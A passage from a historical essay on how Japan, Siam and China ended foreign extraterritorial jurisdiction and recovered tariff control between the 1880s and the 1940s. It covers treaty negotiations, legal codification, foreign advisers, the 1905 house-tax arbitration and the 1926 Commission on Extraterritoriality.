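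Boissonade was right about Japanese defendants. He gave less weight to what Japan would have gained by replacing the courts of more than a dozen foreign states with one set of courts on Japanese soil. But copies of his objections circulated widely, and the public did not want foreign judges on any terms. Inoue suspended the conference in July 1887 and resigned in September. Protesters kept coming to Tokyo with petitions on the treaties, taxes and free speech, and in December the government expelled several hundred of them from the city.

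### Okuma and the bomb

Okuma Shigenobu, who became foreign minister in February 1888, negotiated with the powers one at a time. After his treaty with Mexico, he offered the larger powers access to the interior on terms better for Japan than those Inoue had obtained. Foreign judges would sit only on the highest court, in cases with foreign defendants, and consular courts would continue in the settlements for a few years. The United States, Germany and Russia signed in 1889.

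On 19 April 1889 *The Times* of London printed his terms. The Tokyo newspaper *Nippon* published them from 31 May, and opposition spread across the country. Ayako Hotta-Lister, writing in Cortazzi and colleagues, notes a belief that *Nippon* got them from Komura Jutaro, an official in the foreign ministry's translation department. Komura later became foreign minister and completed the revision in 1911.

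Okuma's opponents, unlike Inoue's, could argue that foreign judges would be unconstitutional, because the constitution of February 1889 gave Japanese subjects the right to hold public office and a judge was a public officer. The constitution did not expressly exclude foreigners, but the government considered requiring the judges to become Japanese subjects first. On 18 October a member of a nationalist society threw a bomb at Okuma's carriage. Okuma lost a leg, the cabinet resigned, and Japan never put the signed treaties into force.

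### Aoki and the attack at Otsu

Aoki Shuzo, the next foreign minister, refused to accept any foreign judges. His government argued that a country with Western-style legal codes and a parliament should not have them.

British residents were furious. In December 1889 John Lowder, a lawyer who had hoped for a judgeship under Inoue's plan, wrote to *The Times* in protest, and in September 1890 he helped organise a large meeting in Yokohama. Those attending resolved that it was too soon to end extraterritoriality and that it was unfair of Japan not to let foreigners own land.

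The protest had little effect. Hoare finds that the big trading firms stayed out of it, and the British minister, Hugh Fraser, noted much talk of the "good old days and Sir Harry Parkes". British officials had begun to think that the ports were too small a market to be worth defending if that meant forgoing trade in the interior. Fraser's predecessor had warned the Yokohama chamber of commerce in 1886 that "blind adherence to the old ways" was losing it business. In 1890 Britain sent Aoki a draft that accepted the end of consular courts after an interval.

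On 11 May 1891, a policeman at Otsu, near Kyoto, slashed the visiting heir to the Russian throne with a sword. The prince survived, but the foreign minister, Aoki, resigned over the attack and the treaty talks lapsed. The government wanted the policeman executed under the law that protected Japan's own imperial family. The country's highest court held that this law did not cover foreign princes and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The ruling gave Japan good evidence that its judges could resist their own government.

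### What the opposition achieved

Opposition at home had by now defeated two sets of terms, and each time it pushed Japan to demand more. The proposed terms gave foreign judges a majority in 1887, a few seats on one court in 1889, and none in 1890. Japanese negotiators could truthfully tell the powers that no minister who conceded foreign judges was likely to stay in office.

This was useful only if the powers feared something worse than a tougher treaty. By 1893 they had some reason to. Opposition parties in the Diet, the new parliament, wanted the government to enforce the old treaties strictly, which would have kept foreigners inside the ports and ended the passports that let them travel inland. Others wanted to repudiate the treaties. The government dissolved the Diet that December, partly to stop the campaign. Nigel Brailey, another contributor to Cortazzi and colleagues, suggests that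 the powers worried less about making concessions to Japan than about it withdrawing into isolation again. His evidence is mostly indirect, but the idea helps explain why Britain kept negotiating as Japan's terms hardened.

The opposition also kept consular courts in place until 1899, probably several years longer than they would have lasted under Inoue's plan. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much worse foreign judges in Japanese courts would have been than foreign consuls in their own courts.

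### The codes

Granville had asked for a code of laws and trustworthy courts. Japan's main reforms came in this order:

| Reform | Enacted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of torture in criminal cases | 1879 | 1879 |
| Penal code and code of criminal procedure | 1880 | 1882 |
| Constitution | February 1889 | November 1890 |
| Law on the organisation of the courts | 1890 | 1890 |
| Code of civil procedure | 1890 | 1891 |
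| First civil code | 1890 | Never |
| First commercial code | 1890 | Partly in 1893, the rest in July 1898 |
| Second civil code | 1896 and 1898 | July 1898 |
| Second commercial code | March 1899 | June 1899 |

The work began in 1870, when Eto Shinpei, later the justice minister, had a scholar start translating the French civil code. According to JACAR, Eto cared more about speed than accuracy. The translator had no French–Japanese dictionary and asked to go to France to study. Eto thought it would be quicker to bring a French lawyer to Japan, and Boissonade arrived in November 1873. He stayed for 22 years, helped end torture, and drafted the two criminal codes and much of the first civil code.

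The civil code was the hardest to enact. Critics said Boissonade's version would undermine the Japanese family, and lawyers trained in English law disliked its French model. The Diet postponed it in 1892. Ume Kenjiro, who had studied under Boissonade at the justice ministry's law school, helped draft its replacement.

Foreign residents criticized Japan's new laws. In 1881 the *Japan Gazette*, a British paper in Yokohama, complained that they did not provide for a jury system, which it credited to Alfred the Great. Some of the criticism came from hostility to any change, but merchants had a better reason to worry about the gap in civil law. When Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, the country had no civil code in force and only part of a commercial one. Britain signed before the codes were complete, accepting Japan's promise to finish them as a condition of the change.

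### The bargain of 16 July 1894

Mutsu Munemitsu, who had signed the Mexican treaty, became foreign minister in 1892. He moved the talks to London, where Japanese protesters could not easily follow them, and sent Aoki, by then minister in Berlin, to conduct them. Aoki and the British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, signed a treaty on 16 July 1894. Its full text is in The World and Japan Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*.

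Japan most wanted to end the jurisdiction of British courts in Japan, and Article XX provided that this jurisdiction would "absolutely and without notice cease" when the treaty came into force. Japanese courts would take over, with no foreign judges or transitional courts.

In return, Articles I and III allowed British subjects to live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan, and to own or rent houses, factories and shops. They could lease land for homes and business, but the treaty gave them no right to own it. Japanese subjects received the same rights in Britain.

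Neither Japan nor Britain got its main benefit from the 1894 treaty at once. Under Article XXI, the treaty could not take effect until at least five years after it was signed, and Japan had to give a year's notice first. In a separate note, Japan agreed not to give this notice until its remaining legal codes were in operation. The last parts of the civil code came into force on 16 July 1898, four years to the day after the signing, when Japan first became free to give notice. In the meantime, British travellers could get passports valid for up to twelve months for any part of Japan.

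Japan did not recover its tariff autonomy. A protocol fixed the duties on a list of British goods:

- 5 per cent on rails, pig iron and cement.
- 8 per cent on cotton and woollen yarn.
- 10 per cent on cotton and woollen cloth.
- 15 per cent on silk and sole leather.

Japan could set its own rates on everything else. The duty on cloth was twice the old one, but Britain accepted no matching limits on its own tariff.

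The protocol was due to take effect one month after ratification, but it kept Britain's most-favoured-nation rights. The increases therefore came in only in 1899, when Japan had agreements with the other powers.

Two other provisions favoured Britain. British ships could keep carrying cargo between most of the open ports, and Article XV made most-favoured-nation treatment mutual but unconditional, whereas Okuma had made it conditional in the Mexican treaty.

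### The treaty and the war with China

Britain and Japan signed the treaty on 16 July 1894, before Japan's war with China began, so it could not have been a reward for victory. The Japanese and Chinese navies first clashed off Korea on 25 July, and Japan declared war on 1 August. Britain and Japan exchanged ratifications in Tokyo on 25 August, before Japan's first major victories, at Pyongyang and near the mouth of the Yalu River, in mid-September.

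The approach of war may still have affected the terms. Mutsu and Aoki were negotiating while Japan prepared to fight, and critics accused them of conceding too much to Britain because of the coming war. If the critics were right, the war explains Japan's concessions on duties and shipping better than it explains Britain's concession on courts. Britain had already been willing to discuss ending its courts in Japan in 1890, when no war was expected.

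### The other powers

The United States signed its revised treaty on 22 November 1894, when Japan was winning its war with China. The text in govinfo's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan* closely follows the British treaty. It also ends consular courts, and it sets 17 July 1899 as the date it takes effect. Unlike the British treaty, it makes most-favoured-nation treatment conditional, as was usual in American treaties, and it preserves each country's right to restrict "the immigration of laborers" despite the promise of free entry.

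Germany did not sign until April 1896 and France until August, which suggests that Japan's military success was not decisive. Ito Hirobumi, then prime minister, told Satow in August 1895 that France wanted concessions for its exports and that both countries wanted their citizens to be able to own land in Japan. A former journalist told Satow the following March that Germany would not sign until Japan ordered a battleship and a cruiser from it. This was gossip, but the German government was certainly competing for such orders.

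Britain's colonies were another difficulty. Article XIX excluded India, Canada and the Australian colonies unless they joined within two years, and joining meant letting Japanese people enter and settle freely. Several Australian colonies objected, as did British Columbia. Saionji Kinmochi, the acting foreign minister, resented that they grouped the Japanese with the Chinese. Okuma, back in office in 1896, warned Satow that Japan must be able to cancel any such arrangement at a year's notice. Most of the settler colonies stayed out, and although Japan had won legal equality for its courts, its emigrants still did not have equal treatment abroad.

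Most of the revised treaties took effect on 17 July 1899. France and Austria-Hungary had agreed on 4 August, but the authorities in Osaka and Kobe did not want to wait that long to take over the foreign settlements. Foreign residents had predicted the worst for years, but Hoare writes that there was no sudden rush of arrests and that foreign life in the ports went on much as before.

### Leases without end and the house tax

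The perpetual leases in the settlements caused a longer dispute. Leaseholders paid the Japanese government a fixed yearly rent. During the talks with Britain, the negotiators considered making the leaseholders owners and taxing them like Japanese subjects, but confirmed the leases instead. Article XVIII barred Japan from adding any conditions to "such property" beyond those in the leases.

Japan accepted that this exempted the land from tax but began to tax the buildings. In a 1901 dispatch published by the U.S. State Department, an American diplomat predicted that Japan would not exempt a house merely because it stood on leased ground. In August 1902 Japan agreed with Britain, France and Germany to take the question to arbitration. The three European governments chose Louis Renault, a French law professor, and Japan chose Motono Ichiro, its minister in Paris. The two men picked Gregers Gram,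 a former Norwegian minister of state, as the third member.

Japan argued that the state owned the land and the leaseholders owned the buildings, so a promise about leased property covered only the land. It added that foreigners had escaped tax on their buildings under the old treaties only because the consular courts would not enforce Japanese tax law.

On 22 May 1905, the tribunal ruled against Japan by two votes to one (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Japanese House Tax*, 1905). Gram and Renault, in the majority, reasoned that Japan had leased the land for building, and that in some places a leaseholder who failed to build would lose it. Buildings had gone untaxed for many years, and Japan had never formally reserved a right to tax them. Japan's own representative in the treaty talks had proposed "maintenance of the status quo in the foreign settlements", without saying that he meant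 only the land. Gram and Renault therefore concluded that the tax exemption covered existing buildings and any that leaseholders might build later.

The negotiating record was the strongest evidence against Japan. The majority was less convincing on the consular courts. It said that Japan had not proved its explanation, but a government that could not enforce a tax against foreigners had little reason to keep demanding it. Japan also made a fair point that the German government had linked the exemption to the Japanese state's ownership of the land. The majority answered that Germany could not have meant to accept less than Britain, especially since it had a most-favoured-nation clause. Motono recorded his "entire disagreement" with the reasoning and the result.

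Japan tried again in 1911, offering to replace the leases with ownership of the land. The two sides could not agree on compensation, and Hotta-Lister dates the final settlement to 1937.

### Tariff autonomy in 1911

Unlike the treaty of 1858, the 1894 treaty could expire. Either side could give notice once it had been in force for eleven years, and it would end a year later. Japan could therefore set its own tariff from July 1911, whether or not Britain signed a new treaty.

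Komura Jutaro began preparing to renegotiate the treaties in 1908, at the start of his second term as foreign minister. The war with Russia in 1904–05 had left the government short of money, and Japan was buying far more from Britain than it sold there. Komura decided to give notice to thirteen countries at once and to bargain with Britain first, because he expected it to be the hardest to satisfy and thought the others would follow. His ministry calculated that duties on British goods would have to rise to three or even five times their old level. Machinery and textile manufacturers complained to the British government that this would destroy their trade with Japan. The Diet passed a milder tariff in March 1910. Britain still objected, but Japan gave notice in July.

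Japan's legal freedom was now almost complete, but it had reasons not to use all of it. Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902, the alliance was due to expire in 1915, and Japan hoped to borrow more in London. Kato Takaaki, the ambassador there, warned Komura in August 1910 that opponents of the new tariff were already saying that Britain should not renew the alliance. He also feared that the quarrel might help replace Britain's Liberal government, which believed in free trade, with the Conservatives, who wanted tariffs of their own.

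Komura insisted that any limit on Japan's duties must be part of a mutual bargain. This was awkward, because Britain already let most Japanese goods in free and had few duties to cut. In December the two sides found a formula: Britain would promise to keep its duties at zero. They signed on 3 April 1911, and the treaty took effect on 17 July. Under Article 8, as printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between the United Kingdom and Japan* (1911), they exchanged the following:

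| Britain received | Japan received |
|---|---|
| Maximum Japanese duties on certain paints, linen yarns, cotton and woollen cloths, and iron and steel products | Free entry to Britain for ten goods: plain silk, silk handkerchiefs, copper, straw plait, camphor, bamboo baskets, rush mats, lacquerware, rapeseed oil and cloisonné |

Britain obtained detailed protection for its textile trade. The tariff schedule set separate duties on plain cotton cloth according to its weight and the number of threads in a five-millimetre square. British merchants also kept unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment, but British ships lost their general right to carry cargo between Japanese ports.

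Japanese newspapers and opposition politicians complained that Japan had cut its duties and got almost nothing back. They were nearly right about the immediate effect, but Britain's promise not to tax ten goods had some value because it would have bound a Conservative government while Article 8 was in force.

More importantly, Japan could end the British rates on its own, which it could not do with the earlier tariffs. After one year either side could ask to change the schedule. If six months of talks failed, that side could cancel Article 8 on six months' notice and keep the rest of the treaty. Japan could therefore have ended the rates by about the middle of 1913. It left them in place until 1918, which suggests that it accepted them to keep good relations with its ally. The two governments had renewed the alliance on 13 July 1911, four days before the new tariff began.

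The United States had signed a new treaty in February, before Britain. Germany and several smaller powers followed in May and June, and France in August. Kawashima argues that mutual tariff cuts made agreement easier with the central European states, which were used to trading one reduction for another. A few countries took much longer to replace their old treaties, with Portugal doing so only in 1932.

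## Siam's revision through legal codes, foreign advisers and ceded territory

When Japan recovered control of its tariff in July 1911, Siam still could not raise its general import duty above 3 per cent, and foreign consuls could still take some cases out of its courts. Siam was far weaker than Japan and lay between British-held Burma and Malaya and French Indochina. It ended the foreign privileges in stages between 1883 and 1938, ceding territory in several of them.

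Siam had tried to revise everything at once and failed. *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, Suthiwartnarueput's 1956 thesis based on British, French and American archives, describes a mission to Europe in 1880 that asked for higher duties and a licensing system for liquor sellers. Britain accepted both in a draft, but not all the other treaty powers agreed, so nobody signed it. Siam then asked only for control over imported liquor, because cheap Chinese spirits were undercutting the state's monopoly. Every treaty power consented between 1883 and 1885.

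### Protection papers for sale

Few people in Siam could use a consular court in 1855. As Britain and France took over the neighbouring countries, Burmese, Malay, Vietnamese, Lao and Cambodian residents of Siam could claim the privilege too. Consuls also extended it to protégés, people from outside their empires whom they chose to protect, most of them Chinese. In 1909 the consulates had 22,935 registered Asian subjects and protégés, including 16,215 under France and 5,390 under Britain.

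In the 1890s the Siamese legation in Paris complained that people were openly buying and selling blank French protection papers. It said that criminals got the papers before committing crimes, and that Siamese soldiers got them and then disobeyed orders. Siam had an interest in making this sound bad, but Maurice de Bunsen, the British minister in Bangkok, also thought nobody could have foreseen the situation when the treaties were signed. He was alarmed by the idea that Britain might take Bangkok's 100,000 Chinese residents under its protection to stop France from doing so, and asked, "Why should the Chinese have better justice here than in their own country?"

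Consular justice was not always good. In the early 1880s William Palgrave, the British consul-general, sentenced Ai Baa to three years in prison for murdering a Siamese policeman. When the Siamese government protested at the light sentence, Palgrave replied that the evidence had been too weak to convict him under British law. The British government's lawyers answered that Palgrave should then have acquitted him.

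### The court at Chiang Mai

The teak forests around Chiang Mai, in the north, attracted traders and bandits from British Burma. Reaching the British court in Bangkok, less than 500 miles away, could take months. An 1874 treaty with British India let Siamese courts try bandits of any nationality who were caught where the robbery had happened.

A second treaty, signed on 3 September 1883, went much further. Siamese judges at Chiang Mai would hear every case involving British subjects in three northern provinces. The British vice-consul could attend and comment, and could move the case to his own court at any time before judgment if the defendant was British. This right of transfer was known as evocation.

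Evocation made the experiment safe for Britain by letting it take back any case that seemed to be going wrong. British officials used the right only three times between 1884 and 1902, and the two governments extended the court's jurisdiction to eleven provinces and towns. Such rare use suggests that the officials trusted the court, but judges may also have taken care not to provoke the vice-consul because they knew a case could be taken from them.

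### French gunboats and French lists

In July 1893, during a dispute over the lands east of the Mekong River, two French gunboats forced their way up to Bangkok and France blockaded the port. Siam had counted on Britain to step in to protect Britain's large trade there, but Britain offered only friendly advice. Siam gave up the east bank and paid an indemnity, and French troops occupied the port of Chanthaburi as security.

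The peace terms also required Siam to release people from the east bank and Cambodia whom it was holding. Siamese armies had brought many families from those lands as prisoners of war generations earlier. France claimed the right to register them and all their descendants as its subjects or protégés, even if they stayed in Siam. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, remarked that he might qualify too, since he had Cambodian ancestors. France registered about 6,000 people from 1893 to 1897 and another 8,000 in the next fourteen months.

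King Chulalongkorn decided to settle the question with Britain first and use the result as a precedent. Under an agreement of 1899, Britain's Asian subjects could pass its protection to their children born in Siam, but not to their grandchildren. France accepted the same limit in 1904. In return for accepting it and leaving Chanthaburi, France received two provinces and the part of Luang Prabang west of the Mekong, and Siam accepted the protected status of everyone already on the French lists. Siam had negotiated a settlement in 1902 that conceded less, but supporters of colonial expansion in France prevented its ratification.

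### Land for jurisdiction

The exchange of 1907 began with Fernand Bernard, a French officer who was marking out the new border. He found that two districts France had just acquired, Dan Sai and Trat, were of little use to it. He proposed that France return them and give up jurisdiction over its Asian subjects in Siam if Siam ceded Battambang and Siem Reap, the province that contains Angkor. Britain made a similar bargain with Siam in 1909. *Minister King to the Secretary of State*, a dispatch from the American minister in Bangkok, contains the text.

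| | France, 23 March 1907 | Britain, 10 March 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| Siam gave up | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon | Its rights over Kedah, Perlis, Kelantan and Trengganu |
| Siam recovered | Dan Sai and Trat | No land |
| Who came under Siamese courts | Asian subjects and protégés | All British subjects |
| What they received | The right to own land, live and travel anywhere in Siam | The same |

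People whom the consulates had already registered went before International Courts. These were Siamese courts, often the ordinary provincial ones, that followed special rules when a foreigner was involved. Suppose that in 1910 a Bangkok rice miller wanted to sue a customer for an unpaid bill:

- If the customer was Vietnamese and had registered with the French before the 1907 treaty, the miller went to an International Court. The French consul could still take the case over, because Siam had no civil code yet.
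- If the customer was Vietnamese and had registered later, an ordinary Siamese court heard the case and the consul had no say.
- If the customer was a French citizen, the miller had to use the French consular court, as before.
- If the customer was Burmese and a British subject, a European legal adviser had to sit in the Siamese court.
- If the customer was English, the adviser sat as a judge and his opinion prevailed.

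The last rule resembled the plan for foreign judges that led Inoue Kaoru to resign as Japan's foreign minister in 1887. As an absolute monarch with no parliament, Chulalongkorn could accept terms that had proved politically impossible in Japan.

In return, Siam got a fixed test of progress. The treaties of 1907 and 1909 listed the laws it had to enact: a penal code, a civil and commercial code, codes of procedure and a law on the courts. By contrast, Britain had told Japan in 1872 that it would yield jurisdiction in proportion to Japan's "enlightenment", which Britain would judge. In Siam, the right of transfer lapsed subject by subject as each law appeared, and the International Courts would close when the list was complete. Siam's penal code came into force on 22 September 1908, and from that day the French consul could no longer remove a case on a question the code covered.

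Britain also cancelled a secret convention of 1897 and arranged a loan for a railway down the peninsula. *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* (2025), originally a London thesis of 1966, concludes that the 1909 treaty put Siam on a par with a European country in legal matters. This overstates Siam's position, since no European country had to let a foreign adviser overrule its judges. Devawongse plainly did not regard the matter as finished, for he obtained a written promise that Britain would consider dropping the adviser rule "upon its merits alone", without expecting anything in return.

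Whether Siam gave up too much depends partly on whether it could have kept the land. Siam and France may both have given up things they expected to lose. Britain and France had recognised each other's spheres of influence in Siam in 1896 and 1904, and many people thought that France would get Battambang and Siem Reap sooner or later. France needed its courts in Siam less once a French lawyer was drafting Siam's codes.

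### Codes and advisers

Foreigners had good reason to object to Siam's old criminal law, under which someone who stole from the treasury could have molten silver poured down his throat. Suthiwartnarueput finds the old civil law reasonable even by Western standards, but the courts were slow and confusing. One body decided who won a case and another set the damages or punishment, while several ministries ran their own courts.

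A Ministry of Justice, set up in 1892, began to bring these courts into one system. It opened a law school, sent students abroad and hired young European lawyers, who learned Siamese before sitting in court. In 1903–04 Bangkok's courts had 12,322 cases and finished all but 177. This is strong evidence that delays had fallen, though it does not show how good the judgments were.

Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian international lawyer, was the government's first general adviser. Edward Strobel, an American, succeeded him after Siam failed to find a loyal and capable candidate in Europe (Oblas, 1972). The Siamese minister in Paris also thought an American would win sympathy from a country whose influence in Asia was growing. Strobel and three of his successors, Jens Westengard, Eldon James and Francis Sayre, were all Harvard law professors.

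By Suthiwartnarueput's account, Siam's financial adviser was traditionally English and its legislative adviser French. This suggests that nationality influenced the appointments, although he writes that it did not. Georges Padoux, who was legislative adviser from 1905 and worked on the codes, was also France's consul-general in Bangkok while he held the post. The arrangement gave each power some confidence in the reforms, but it also put a French official in charge of drafting Siamese law.

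*The First American Advisers in Thai History* (Numnonda, 1974) credits the advisers with part of Siam's success in law reform and treaty revision. Sir Josiah Crosby, a former British minister in Bangkok, went further and said that without them Siam could not have kept Western governments out of its internal affairs. The advisers sometimes recommended concessions. Strobel favoured ceding the provinces in 1907 to remove a cause of friction with France. Advisers could achieve little when a foreign government did not want to revise its treaty. Westengard lobbied Washington before the United States entered the First World War, arguing that Germany would follow an American example, but Siam had no new American treaty until 1920 (Oblas, 1971).

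### The American treaty of 1920

Siam joined the First World War on the Allied side in 1917. The peace treaties ended the privileges of Germany, Austria and Hungary in Siam. In December 1919 the American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, accepted in principle that Siam should control its own tariff.

Siam's minister in Washington, Prabha Karavongse, then argued that the United States could safely go first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* (1920), he promised that Americans would keep most-favoured-nation treatment, so no competitor could pay less than they did. He was right, but the same promise meant that American consent would bring Siam no revenue until the other powers agreed.

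Lansing's successor, Bainbridge Colby, made the condition explicit on 4 May 1920 in *The Secretary of State to the Siamese Minister (Karavongse)*. The United States would accept higher duties only if every other power with special tariff rights approved them freely, without asking for any particular benefit in return. Japan's 1878 convention with the United States had also depended on the other powers, but the ban on such benefits was new. It gave Siam a good reason to refuse any power that demanded a benefit for its consent, because granting one would release the United States from its promise.

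The United States offered to give up its consular courts but wanted to keep the right of transfer until five years after all the Siamese codes were in force. Siam asked it to drop the five-year period. Colby replied that the president could not agree, and Siam accepted the American draft. The two countries signed on 16 December 1920.

### Sayre and the European treaties

Siam now had a model to show the European powers. In 1924–25 it sent Sayre, its foreign affairs adviser and President Wilson's son-in-law, to negotiate with them. By 1927 it had new treaties with the remaining powers.

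Britain signed on 14 July 1925. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and Siam* (1926) closely follows the American terms. Britain accepted higher duties on the same condition, that all the other powers consent freely and without compensation. British subjects came fully under Siamese courts, and the rule that a European adviser's opinion should prevail was dropped. But until five years after the last code, Britain could transfer any case with a British defendant out of any Siamese court except the supreme court. This was partly a step back for Siam, because Britain had already given up the right of transfer in matters covered by a code under the 1909 treaty. Consuls who used the new right would still have to apply Siamese law in those matters.

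In a letter printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Notes exchanged between the United Kingdom and Siam* (1926), Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, disclaimed any wish to interfere but suggested that Siam keep its European legal advisers, make a fair share of them British and employ an English lawyer at its law school. He worried that the new codes, which were based on Roman law, would complicate British commercial cases. Siam promised to keep the advisers until it was convinced that its own judges no longer needed them, which left the decision to Siam.

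Siam put the last of its codes into force in 1935, so the right of transfer could have lasted until 1940, but Siam did not wait that long. Unlike the treaty of 1855, the new British treaty could be ended on a year's notice after ten years, and a clause ensured that ending it would not revive the older treaties. In November 1936 Siam gave notice to the United States too, asking to end a "theoretical and unused right of evocation", according to a note published by the U.S. State Department. Sayre, by then an American assistant secretary of state, discussed the replacement treaty with the Siamese minister.

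Koompirochana finds that Britain was the first to give up the last privileges, 82 years after obtaining them. Other powers followed in 1937 and 1938, and the new treaties restored Siam's full control over its courts and taxes.

### "Never colonised"

Thai nationalists are proud that Siam was never colonised. Unlike Burma, Vietnam and Cambodia, it never had a foreign governor. But Craven points out that defining colonialism as formal rule leaves out "informal empire", in which a stronger state gets much of what it wants through trade and treaties.

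*Sovereign Necropolis*, New Mandala's review of a 2020 book by the historian Trais Pearson, describes how Bangkok's trams killed and maimed people on the tracks. Foreign legations distrusted Siamese evidence about deaths, so the government had to hire a foreign doctor to perform autopsies. Pearson sometimes calls Siam "semi-colonial" but prefers "diminished" or "constrained" sovereignty, which fits the treaties better. Siam's government made its own laws, chose its own advisers and could bargain over the powers it had lost, but it could not apply all its laws to everyone. The Netherlands, for instance, refused to let a law on compulsory schooling apply to its Asian subjects.

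The concessions Siam made by adopting European legal forms are harder to measure than the land it ceded. Tanodomdej (2024), in a review of *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, criticises the assumption that Siam had to adopt European law to become an equal. Siam had little choice about the model, since the treaties specified the codes it needed. But the reforms also served Chulalongkorn's own purposes, because they gave Bangkok control over courts that ministries and provincial officials had run separately.

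Tanodomdej also examines what happened to Siam's tributaries, the smaller states whose rulers acknowledged its king. Chiang Mai had its own prince, and by custom Siam needed his consent to exercise jurisdiction there. In the 1874 treaty, Siam agreed to send judges to his city and to make him police the border, so British demands helped Bangkok tighten its control over him. None of the rulers of the four Malay states that Siam traded to Britain in 1909 signed the treaty.

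## China's recovery of tariff autonomy and jurisdiction, 1919–1943

Siam's treaties of 1907 and 1909 named the legal codes that would end foreign jurisdiction, but China had only a vaguer promise. In a commercial treaty of 1902, Britain agreed to give up its courts in China once it was "satisfied" with Chinese laws, the arrangements for administering them, and "other conditions". The United States and Japan made almost the same promise in 1903, as did Sweden in 1908. Willoughby's *Foreign Rights and Interests in China* (1927), an American legal treatise, reprints the British text.

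The treaty did not define the last test, so China could enact every code and still fail it. But the promise was an admission that foreign jurisdiction was temporary, and Chinese diplomats reminded the powers of it for decades. A commission began drafting codes in 1904, and modern courts opened in 1910. The Qing dynasty fell in 1912, however, and from 1916 regional army commanders known as warlords fought for control of the republic that replaced it. The powers dealt with whichever government held Beijing.

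### Privileges lost through war and revolution

Legal reform contributed little to China's first successes. China declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary on 14 August 1917 and treated its treaties with them as ended, which put German and Austro-Hungarian nationals under Chinese courts. China made a separate agreement with Germany in 1921. Brang (2026), in *Inequality and its Afterlives*, calls it the republic's first formally equal treaty with a European great power.

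Russia lost its privileges in China through revolution. In 1919 and 1920 the Bolsheviks offered to give up what the tsars had taken. Beijing stopped recognising the old regime's consuls in 1920. In its 1924 treaty with China, the Soviet Union confirmed the end of Russian courts there but kept a share in the main railway across Manchuria.

German merchants rebuilt their trade in the 1920s without consular courts, which weakened the argument that foreign business in China depended on them. But China could not end the treaty privileges of Britain, the United States, France or Japan in the same way, because those countries had won the war with China on their side.

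### Paris and Washington

At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, China's delegates cared most about Shandong, the province where Japan had seized a German-leased port in 1914. They also raised extraterritoriality. They admitted that Chinese justice did not yet match that of the most advanced countries, and asked the powers to give up the privilege once China had brought five codes into force and opened modern courts in every district where foreigners lived. China expected to do this by the end of 1924. The proposal was in effect the kind of bargain Siam already had.

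The conference took no action on the courts and gave Germany's rights in Shandong to Japan. Ku (1994), in *Abolition of China's Unequal Treaties and the Search for Regional Stability*, describes how President Woodrow Wilson, in whom the Chinese had placed their hopes, decided that it was better to "live up to a bad treaty" than to tear it up. Britain and France had promised Japan their support in 1917, and Wilson thought they had to keep their word. China refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles but joined the League of Nations by signing the peace treaty with Austria.

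Wilson had told the Chinese that the League would protect them. Article 19 of its Covenant let the Assembly, where every member had a vote, advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable", but the vote had to be unanimous and the advice was not binding. In 1925 China proposed a resolution that cited Article 19, but the Assembly adopted a version that omitted the article and expressed hope for "a satisfactory solution". In 1929 China asked only for a committee to study how the article might work. Other members feared that any use of it would unsettle the rest of the peace settlement. Germany supported China, which Ku thinks may have done more harm than good, because everyone knew Germany wanted to revise the Treaty of Versailles.

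The United States called the Washington Conference of 1921–22 to limit navies and settle disputes in the Pacific. There the Chinese jurist Wang Chung-hui asked the powers to set a date for giving up their courts in China. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, replied that they had already agreed to this in principle in 1902 and 1903. The remaining question was how well Chinese courts worked, and the conference resolved to send a commission to find out. Each power could reject the commission's advice, but none could demand a special favour from China in return for accepting it.

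China did better on other matters. Japan agreed to return the leased territory in Shandong after thirty-six meetings attended by American and British observers. The powers promised to seek no new spheres of influence and to close their post offices in China, but they did not restore its tariff autonomy. Their customs treaty raised duties back to an effective 5 per cent and provided for another conference to prepare for abolishing likin, the inland tax on goods, and to allow China a small surtax on imports (UK Foreign Office 1925).

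Both the commission and the tariff conference met years late. The commission should have met by May 1922 but first sat in January 1926. China asked for a delay until 1923 so that it could translate its legal codes, but France was mainly responsible for the longer delay. It wanted its share of the Boxer indemnity in gold rather than in francs, which had lost much of their value, and it held up both meetings until China gave way.

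### The Commission on Extraterritoriality

Members from thirteen countries, including China, served on the commission in Beijing and signed a unanimous report on 16 September 1926. However, Wang Chung-hui, who signed for China, added that he did not approve every statement in its findings.

The commission found that China had made considerable progress with its codes, modern courts and prisons. But it also found that military commanders ignored people's civil rights, and that many supposed laws were only orders that the president or the justice ministry could change at any time. It recommended that, before the powers gave up their courts, China protect its judges from interference, complete eight sets of laws ranging from a civil code to a patent law, and replace the old magistrates' courts with properly funded new ones. It suggested that once China had carried out the main recommendations,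 the powers might consider giving up jurisdiction by stages, perhaps one region at a time.

The commission criticised the foreign system as well. It told the powers to make these changes in the meantime:

- Consular courts should apply Chinese laws as far as practicable.
- Foreign officials should stop sitting in on most cases that foreigners brought against Chinese defendants in modern courts.
- Consuls should stop extending protection to Chinese people and to businesses that were really Chinese-owned.
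- Foreigners should pay Chinese taxes that their own governments recognised as applying to them.

This improved on the promise of 1902 because China now had a list of conditions. But no ministry in Beijing could protect judges from generals who did not obey it, so China could not meet the most important condition until someone won the civil wars. Willoughby also reports a Chinese argument, which the powers seldom answered, that people would not respect a government that visibly lacked authority over foreigners on its own soil, and that a government without respect could not build good courts. Ku adds that the powers made China less stable by backing rival warlords. The commission was probably right about the state of the courts, but its advice made the end of foreign privileges depend on stability, which those privileges made harder to achieve.

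Willoughby had once favoured appointing foreign judges, nominated with the powers' approval, to Chinese courts. By 1925 he thought Chinese nationalism had made this impracticable, much as public anger had in Japan in the 1880s. He predicted that China would simply denounce the treaties, declaring itself no longer bound by them, when it felt strong enough.

### Strikes, boycotts and the British concessions

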